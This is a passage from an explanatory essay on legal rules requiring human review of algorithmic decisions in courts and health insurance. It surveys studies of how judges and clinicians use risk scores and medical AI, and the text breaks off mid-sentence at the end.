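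The ban covers software that relies solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It does not cover a tool that supports a human assessment based on objective facts about a crime. This distinction could matter a great deal for a score like Michigan's violence scale, which leaves out the current offense.

Annex III covers the pricing of health insurance, but it does not obviously cover a private insurer's decision to stop paying for a patient who is already insured. A European version of nH Predict, naviHealth's length-of-stay algorithm, might therefore be high-risk when a public health service uses it but not when a private insurer does.

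The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. European hospitals and courts can therefore prepare for Articles 14 and 26, but nobody has yet tested how regulators will enforce them.

A system in an Annex III area can also avoid high-risk status if it does not materially influence the decision, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a personal risk score cannot qualify. Bauer reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, adding a human reviewer does not help a system qualify if the reviewer cannot overturn its output. The Commission took comments on the draft until June 23, 2026, and Bauer still cited it as a draft in September.

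The position of medical devices shown in the table may change. In December 2025, as part of a separate revision of the medical device rules, the Commission proposed moving these devices to a different part of the Act. The Act's requirements would then no longer apply to them directly and would have to be introduced through the medical device rules. If the proposal becomes law, the details of human oversight for diagnostic software could differ considerably from Article 14.

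American medical device law uses human review in almost the opposite way. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyzes medical images cannot qualify for this exemption. The exemption gives developers a reason to show doctors the basis for a recommendation, but it assumes that doctors who can check the reasoning will do so.

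### Decisions reserved for judges

In October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It is a policy for senior judges and the officials who work with them, not a statute. AI may support judicial decisions but not replace them. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. Judges may use only approved tools. Legal Cheek quotes a further rule that AI must not determine the outcome of a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion".

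This is more demanding than Article 14, since a judge has to act on every output instead of just being able to intervene. But how much she can verify depends on the output. The courts' pilots covered tasks such as transcription, summaries and chronologies. A judge can check a summary against the documents. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He explained that he already knew the answer and could recognize an acceptable one.

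A judge cannot verify a risk score in that way. She can check whether the defendant's age and record are correct, but she has no independent answer to compare with a prediction that he is more likely than most to reoffend. If "verify" means confirming that an output is right, the rule seems to exclude risk scores altogether. If checking the inputs is enough, the rule allows a judge to approve a score whose accuracy she cannot assess.

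Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, warned in a lecture that standardized summaries and risk scores could eventually lead to standardized outcomes, according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice*. Requiring a judge to approve each output might not prevent this, because the judge might find nothing wrong with any individual summary yet still see every case in the form the software gave it.

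Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, suggests that the rule should depend on the task. In the speech summarized in the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he finds the case for AI in courts strongest for gathering information, more qualified for analyzing that information or proposing an outcome, and weakest for drafting a judge's reasons. A risk score belongs in the middle category, where he calls for more restraint but not a ban. He also warns of "hidden institutional delegation".

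UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, published in December 2025, likewise treat AI as an aid to human judges. The guidelines are not binding, but a government can adopt them.

Virginia's 2025 statute on AI in criminal justice requires a human decision-maker for pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation, parole and other decisions. The judge or official in charge of each decision must make it. Defendants can challenge an AI system's recommendation with any objection the law otherwise allows.

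The statute is clear about who decides but does not define what deciding involves. The Wisconsin judge who referred to Eric Loomis's risk scores at sentencing would have complied with it. A judge who gave every defendant the sentence that a program recommended would probably comply too, as long as she announced it herself. An appeal court might reverse her on other grounds, but the statute has no equivalent of the European regulators' test of whether the human considered other information.

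### Who may refuse medical care

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. It bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the grounds that the care is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer may still use software during the review, but the software may not base its conclusion solely on data about groups of patients.

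The statute lists what the reviewer must consider, which makes it unlawful to sign a denial without reading the file. A violation is hard to prove, because the signature looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the file.

Other states passed similar laws in 2025, with differences in wording that could decide a case:

- **Nebraska** does not allow an algorithm to be the sole basis for a denial. A physician who glances at a prediction and signs could argue that her own opinion was a second basis.
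- **Texas** bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". Read strictly, this might stop a reviewer from giving a prediction any weight, since the prediction would then have made part of the decision.
- **Arizona** requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, to exercise independent medical judgment, and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

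Arizona's wording comes closest to describing what patients want from a reviewer, but it is also the hardest to enforce because regulators can't directly observe whether someone used independent judgment. The Texas rule is easier to check, at least if the insurer has to keep records of what its software recommended, but it might keep useful evidence from a careful physician.

Under federal rules, a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review a case before a Medicare Advantage plan can refuse care as medically unnecessary. Since 2024, plans have also had to base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the plans, told insurers that year that they could use an algorithm to predict how long a patient would need care after leaving the hospital, but could not end coverage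 based on the prediction alone.

That guidance fits the case of Walter, the Wisconsin patient, almost exactly, though it came years after she was denied coverage in 2019. Even if it had existed then, it might not have prevented the denial, because naviHealth could have said that it relied on its medical director's opinion as well as the prediction.

CMS has since brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which had required prior authorization for relatively few services. Its WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review requests for certain treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes and some knee surgery. The companies can use software to help with reviews, but a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay.

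The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, adjusted for the quality of their work. The clinician who is supposed to protect patients from the software therefore works for a business that can gain from her refusals. Requiring her to be licensed does not address this conflict, which would exist even if the company used no software.

### Why denials and not approvals

The laws on medical coverage let software approve a request without human involvement. This makes sense because the treating doctor who requested the treatment has already judged that the patient needs it, and only a denial overrules that judgment. Patients also benefit from quick approvals. Insurers have a financial reason to deny too much, and a wrongly denied patient may become sicker before anyone reverses the decision.

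Wrong approvals can still do harm. An unnecessary operation exposes a patient to surgical risks, and other members of the plan help pay for it. Appeals are unlikely to reveal these mistakes, because patients rarely appeal approvals of care their doctor ordered. Having a person review every approval would be expensive, but an insurer could audit a sample instead.

A rule limited to denials also has to define a denial. Suppose a nursing home requests 30 days of care and the software approves 16. The insurer might call this an approval, while the patient would call it a denial of 14 days. California's ban on modifying or delaying care covers this case, but if a law mentioned only denials, the two sides could dispute whether it applied.

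Automatic approvals can also influence denials in a subtler way. Suppose software approves 800 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 200 to a physician. Even if she never sees a score, she knows the software approved none of the cases on her desk. She may start out suspicious of requests she would have approved in a mixed pile. An insurer could reduce this effect by mixing in some of the requests the software would have approved. This would take extra time, but it would also show how often she rejects them.

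Criminal courts cannot rely on the same asymmetry. Detention harms the defendant, but a mistaken release can harm somebody else, and neither comes with a treating doctor's recommendation, as medical care does. This is a good reason for Virginia's statute to cover both release and detention decisions. A state that considered mistaken detention worse than mistaken release could still let software approve the release of low-risk defendants and have a judge decide the rest.

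### How far state laws reach

Many patients get no protection from these state laws because federal law limits which health plans states can regulate. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage override nearly all state regulation of those plans. A 1974 federal law also prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, even if a commercial insurer handles the claims. Two people in Los Angeles may therefore carry cards from the same insurer, but Senate Bill 1120 protects only the one whose employer bought insurance instead of paying for care directly.

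President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws more broadly. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of federal funds, and called for a federal law to override state rules. He criticized Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name in the order, but not the laws on medical coverage. The order cannot repeal a state statute by itself; the administration would need a court ruling, an act of Congress, or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make.

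## Do judges make better decisions when they review a risk score?

Judges who see a risk score change some of their decisions, but researchers have found little evidence that the changes reduce crime, missed court dates or time in jail. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

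Whether the law should require a human decision depends partly on whether judges improve on the score when they disagree with it. In one large American city, most judges did worse than an algorithm would have done. In a Wisconsin county, following the score automatically would have burdened more harmless defendants than the judges did. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted mistakes differently.

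### Outcomes that nobody observes

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home until trial, and on what conditions. If she releases him, researchers can later check whether he missed court or the police arrested him again, but if she jails him, nobody finds out whether either would have happened. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judges' decisions select which cases have a known outcome, or label.

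Suppose a judge jails 300 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm would have released 100 of those 300. To find out whether the algorithm is right, a researcher needs to know how those 100 people would have behaved if released. Released defendants with similar records may be a poor guide, because the judge may have jailed the 100 for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat she heard about in court. Relying on that comparison would then understate the risk of releasing them and make the algorithm look better than it was.

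Researchers can get around this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, or by showing judges the score in a random half of cases. They can also avoid it by measuring only what judges decide, but then they cannot tell whether the decisions were right.

### An algorithm against New York's judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they used differences in leniency between judges. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was jailing as many people as a stricter judge would.

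In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" mainly means failing to appear in court, since New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The simulation relied on estimates of how some of the defendants whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released.

This is evidence that an algorithm can predict better than judges who work without one. No judge in the study saw the algorithm's predictions, so the study cannot show how judges would decide if they could consult and overrule them.

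### Kentucky makes scores compulsory

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, and a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) uses the state as one of two case studies. Megan Stevenson analyzed more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed the conditions they set, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly. The effect faded as judges returned to their old habits, and missed court dates and pretrial crime went up a little. Stevenson avoided guessing about individuals by comparing results for all defendants before and after the change, but something else may have changed at the same time.

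Kentucky judges could already see risk scores before June 2011. That month, they also began to receive recommendations of lenient bail, but only for defendants who scored below a cutoff. This allowed Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, although they gave judges no new information about the defendants' risk.

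Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, she can say that she followed the state's advice. Elish worried that operators get blamed for a technology's failures, but here judges may be able to shift some of their own blame onto the technology. If so, a judge's agreement with a recommendation is weak evidence that she finds it convincing.

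In an earlier analysis from 2019, Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants with a moderate risk rating than for similar white defendants with the same rating. Because she studied judges' decisions and not defendants' later behavior, she could not show which overrides were mistaken. Judges may have known something relevant that was not in the data. But a state that adopts a score to make bail more consistent should check for this pattern, because an audit of the score alone would not reveal it.

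### When judges overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and often override the recommendation. They asked whether each judge did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

A strict judge will nearly always have fewer released defendants who miss court dates or are arrested again, because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 70 percent, the algorithm releases the 70 percent with the lowest risk scores. Any remaining difference in these outcomes reflects skill at choosing whom to release.

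This still requires knowing how defendants the judge detained would have behaved if the algorithm had released them. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees similar defendants. Among defendants below a given score, the researchers measured how misconduct changed from the strictest judges to the most lenient, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The estimate depends on the trend continuing. The researchers got similar results with several methods, including one that went no further than the most lenient real judge and calculated bounds for the rest.

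On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin.

The skilled judges were about as experienced as the others and had similar demographics and political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The difference in skill seems to come from how the judges used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require money bail, while the less skilled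 judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

The less skilled judges also paid too much attention to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offense, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, but this did not reduce misconduct.

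So some judges can notice what the model missed, as the argument for human review claims. But requiring a human decision doesn't ensure that one of those judges will make it, and a defendant can't know whether his judge is one of them. A court could find out by tracking the results of each judge's overrides, but it would need many cases per judge to distinguish skill from luck.

Public pressure doesn't appear to improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote, and defendants' misconduct rates barely changed.

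### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. The PSA uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and flags defendants with an elevated risk of violence. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying anything.

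From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the officials who acted as judges at first hearings saw the PSA in a randomly selected half of cases. The prosecution and defense saw it in those cases too. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial:

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
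|---|---|---|
| Both favored a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| PSA favored cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA favored a signature bond, judge required cash | 89 | 70 |
| Both favored cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judges disagreed with the PSA in 30 percent of cases when they didn't see it and in 24 percent when they did. They required cash from about 25 percent of defendants either way, so seeing the PSA had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on the number who did.

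To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers measured two kinds of mistake. A mistaken release is a signature bond for someone whom the police later arrest. An unnecessary cash bail is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers can count only the mistaken releases directly.

Randomization solves this with some simple algebra. Let p be the share of defendants who would be arrested again if everyone got a signature bond. Then

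share with unnecessary cash bail = (1 − p) − (share with a signature bond and no new arrest)

Nobody knows p, but it should be the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance. It therefore cancels when the researchers subtract one half from the other:

change in error rate = (change in share with a signature bond and a new arrest) − (change in share with a signature bond and no new arrest)

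Suppose that showing judges the score raises mistaken releases per 1,000 defendants from 150 to 152 and correct releases from 550 to 568. The judges have made 2 more mistaken releases and 18 fewer unnecessary demands for cash, so their errors have fallen by 16, even though nobody knows how many they made in total.

In the real data, seeing the PSA made no statistically significant difference to either kind of mistake, and the judges' overrides were not reliably correct.

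The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had been followed in every case. Where the judge's decision matched the recommendation, nothing would have changed. In the 195 cases where an unassisted judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, the outcome is known. It is not known in the 89 cases where only the judge wanted cash bail, so the researchers calculated a range from the best to the worst possible outcome and narrowed it using the other half of the trial. They could still conclude that following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed.

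These results come from interim data on about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final report. When a defendant scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, judges who saw the score gave a signature bond in 45 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for judges who did not. But the police arrested 28 percent of defendants for new crimes in the group with the PSA and 27 percent in the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

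In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found only suggestive evidence, from preliminary data, that the PSA made judges more lenient toward women and stricter toward men it rated as risky.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations for the lack of results. The PSA may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also do little, since the researchers estimate that the bail decision changes the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. If so, even perfect predictions would not have helped much, because judges had no effective way to act on them.

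### Why the two courts seem to disagree

Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, which recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, while the judges required it for 25 percent. A stricter rule will produce more unnecessary cash bail even if it ranks defendants just as well as the judges do.

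The way the researchers counted errors also favors leniency. Only about a quarter of the Dane County defendants were arrested for a new crime, so a judge who never required cash would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. If both kinds of mistake count equally, requiring cash makes sense only when a defendant is more likely than not to be arrested again, and few defendants are that risky.

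People may reasonably disagree about whether an unnecessary cash bail is as bad as a mistaken release, so Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the weights of the two mistakes. For new crimes of any kind, the unassisted judges were clearly better than the PSA if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower weights the results were inconclusive, so the evidence that judges were more accurate overall is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. For violent crime, which only 5 percent of defendants went on to commit, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) put the threshold at 0.35 in an earlier version of the paper. The PSA alone was not clearly better than the judges at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

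A defendant in Dane County was therefore probably better off because a judge could reject the PSA's recommendation. But the county could have achieved some of the same benefit by making the formula less strict. A judge can also use information from the hearing that the formula lacks, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city used that information badly. Judges may also learn little at bail hearings. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* describes mostly untrained bail judges who decide on the spot, with limited information and little or no contact with defendants.

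Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reached a more pessimistic conclusion before most of these results appeared. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The typical judge in the city Angelova studied fits his argument, but the best 10 percent do not. Neither study supports replacing judges in bail decisions with whichever risk score a county has bought.

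### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores into felony sentencing, partly to send fewer people to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences in response to high scores and shorter ones in response to low scores. These changes roughly canceled out, and they detected no reduction in incarceration or improvement in public safety. In a 2019 version of the paper, they also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

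Missing outcomes are less of a problem here because the researchers could compare reoffending across everyone sentenced, without judging each decision separately. Most people who go to prison are also eventually released, so researchers can observe their later behavior, although prison may have changed it.

Judges departed systematically from the scores, for example when defendants were young. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. But judges tended to be lenient toward young defendants, in line with a long tradition of treating them as less to blame. If a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same record committed the same burglary, the 19-year-old would get the higher risk score, but many judges would give him the shorter sentence.

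This is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but it may be correct if the sentence should also reflect how much punishment the offender deserves. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges predict badly, because some apparent errors were deliberate. This objection is weaker against the bail studies. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who jails a low-risk defendant because she thinks he deserves it is breaking the rules.

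Even if judges are lenient toward young defendants, some of their overrides may be unwise or unfair. In a 2021 talk on the Virginia research, Stevenson described racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it.

### Language models as judges

The PSA is a simple formula, and a language model might do better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open model from 2024. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA and told it to weigh unnecessary incarceration against the risks of missed court dates and new crimes. Its decisions were harsher than the judges' and would have led to far more unnecessary cash bail. Newer models are much more capable, so this result may not apply to them.

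*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 U.S. federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy for the defendant, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

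GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and an appeal is different from sentencing. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) used a much larger set of about 50,000 decisions to compare GPT-4o and two models from 2025 with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments involved a conflict between following a rule and doing justice in the particular case. No later event, such as an arrest, reveals who was right in such a conflict. The experiments can show how models and people differ, but deciding whose decisions are better requires a view about what the law is for.

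The same difficulty affects software that recommends a sentence. Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using such a tool in 2020 for offenses including drug possession. Magistrates may depart from its recommendations.

### Mercy and proportion

The participants in *Judge AI* had to decide a legal question, so a judge whose answer depended on how likable the defendant seemed was arguably making a mistake. At sentencing, judges can legitimately consider some of the same facts. Remorse, an abusive childhood or a dying parent can be a reason for a lighter sentence even if it has no effect on the chance of another arrest. In a study that counts only arrests, a judge's mercy will look like noise, or like an error if the offender later commits a crime.

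Accuracy also leaves out proportion, the idea that punishment should fit the seriousness of the offense. A shoplifter with a drug habit may be far more likely to reoffend than a man who killed his business partner. A judge who gives the killer the longer sentence has not made a prediction error.

Even at bail, where prediction is the main task, the number of correct predictions doesn't measure how a decision affects the defendant. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* cites an estimate that detention costs a defendant about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits. Two unnecessary detentions count as equal errors even if one defendant loses a weekend and the other loses a job and an apartment. The skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city asked about defendants' finances because the answers helped them predict who would return to court, but a judge can also ask to learn how much detention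 would harm the defendant.

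## Do clinicians catch the mistakes of medical AI?

Clinicians catch some of medical AI's mistakes, but in experiments many accept wrong advice from software, even on cases they had already answered correctly. Yet radiologists in a large Swedish trial found more breast cancers with AI than without it. Both findings can be true because software that is usually right can raise a clinician's overall accuracy and still mislead her in the cases it gets wrong.

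Mistakes are easier to count in medicine than in bail hearings, because a cancer that a radiologist misses often shows up later, and researchers who test doctors on old cases already know the diagnosis. Insurance coverage decisions are harder to study, because no later event shows whether a test was medically necessary.

### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. One experiment it describes, published by Dratsch and colleagues in *Radiology* in 2023, tested automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first 10 were correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the product,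 but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

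The experiment does not show how often this happens in a hospital. No patient depended on the ratings, and the fake product was wrong far more often than software in clinical use. If q is the share of cases in which the software is wrong, then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × (accuracy when the software is right) + q × (accuracy when it is wrong)

When the software is wrong in 30 percent of cases, as in the experiment, an inexperienced radiologist gets about 62 percent of the ratings right. If the software were wrong in only 5 percent of cases, the radiologist would get about 77 percent right. This assumes that radiologists would respond to wrong suggestions in the same way, but they might check less carefully if errors were rarer.

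Software can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without it to 39 percent with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. Still, a missing mark may be harder to catch than a wrong one, because nothing on the screen draws the radiologist's attention to it.

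### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence for combining radiologists with AI comes from the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the final results.

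In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of similar software. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, but it did not decide any case alone.

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The trial also counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that AI was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and the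 plausible range ran from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, which is within that limit.

These figures also give the sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, this is 6.4 ÷ 7.95, or 80.5 percent. Gommers and colleagues report 73.8 percent for ordinary screening, and the difference is statistically significant. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer, so the improvement did not come from recalling more healthy women.

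The benefit to patients is less certain. For every 1,000 women, AI found 1.4 more cancers but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to stay harmless. This makes overdiagnosis somewhat less of a concern.

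MASAI therefore shows that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it. It cannot show whether they do better than AI alone, because no group of women was screened by the software alone. We also cannot tell from a better overall result how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists corrected.

AI predictions do not always make clinicians more accurate. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes an experiment by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them by one measure, but giving them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Most critics of AI worry about the opposite mistake, that reviewers will give its predictions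 too much weight.

### When the software is switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a randomized trial of 685 patients that tested software that marks possible adenomas on the live video. Doctors detected at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients with the software, compared with 40.4 percent without it.

A 2025 study raised the possibility that doctors who get used to AI help during colonoscopies become worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced it. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent).

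The study was not randomized, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, if the doctors tended to use the software for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss of skill would last. Sánchez calls the finding an early signal, which seems right.

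If the effect is real, it is a problem for any law that relies on human reviewers. A hospital might find in the first year that its doctors correct the software's mistakes well, but by the third year this might no longer be true.

### Showing doctors the reasons

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians catch more of the software's mistakes when they can see why it made a prediction. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

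The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73 percent of the time. They then saw six patients with AI predictions, three of which came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw images meant to explain each prediction.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
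| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. They should have revealed the bias because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the images showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

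The American exemption for advisory software assumes that doctors will check the software's reasoning whenever they can. The clinicians' failure to notice such obvious clues is a reason to doubt that assumption.

A language model can provide a written explanation of its answer and cite sources that a doctor can read. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built such a system, CORA, and tested it with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own answers.

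The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Citations strongly influenced them whether CORA was right or wrong. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 77 percent of the time if a source seemed to support it, and 34 percent of the time if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, but in 23 of 25 if none did.

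These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. The questions on which a wrong answer seemed well supported may have been harder. Physicians already persuaded by CORA may also have been more inclined to judge that its sources supported its answer. But the general pattern is plausible, since a citation that appears relevant is a sensible reason to change one's mind.

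### What the physicians could have achieved

The counts that Chanda and colleagues published also show how far the physicians fell short of the best possible result. Across all 736 answers:

- The physicians were right 521 times on their own.
- CORA was right 644 times, or 87.5 percent.
- At least one of them was right 692 times, or 94 percent.
- The physicians were right 608 times after seeing CORA's answer.

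The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but they would have done better still by accepting all its answers. A physician who always knew when to trust CORA's answer over their own would have done much better than with either approach.

Of the 84 correct answers that the physicians missed, they missed 61 by rejecting CORA's answer when it was right and 17 by accepting it when it was wrong. In the other 6, they abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given. Teaching these physicians to be more suspicious of the software could therefore have made them less accurate, unless the added suspicion fell mainly on its wrong answers.

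### Randomized trials with language models

Most of the trials that compared doctors with and without a language model have produced a similar ranking:

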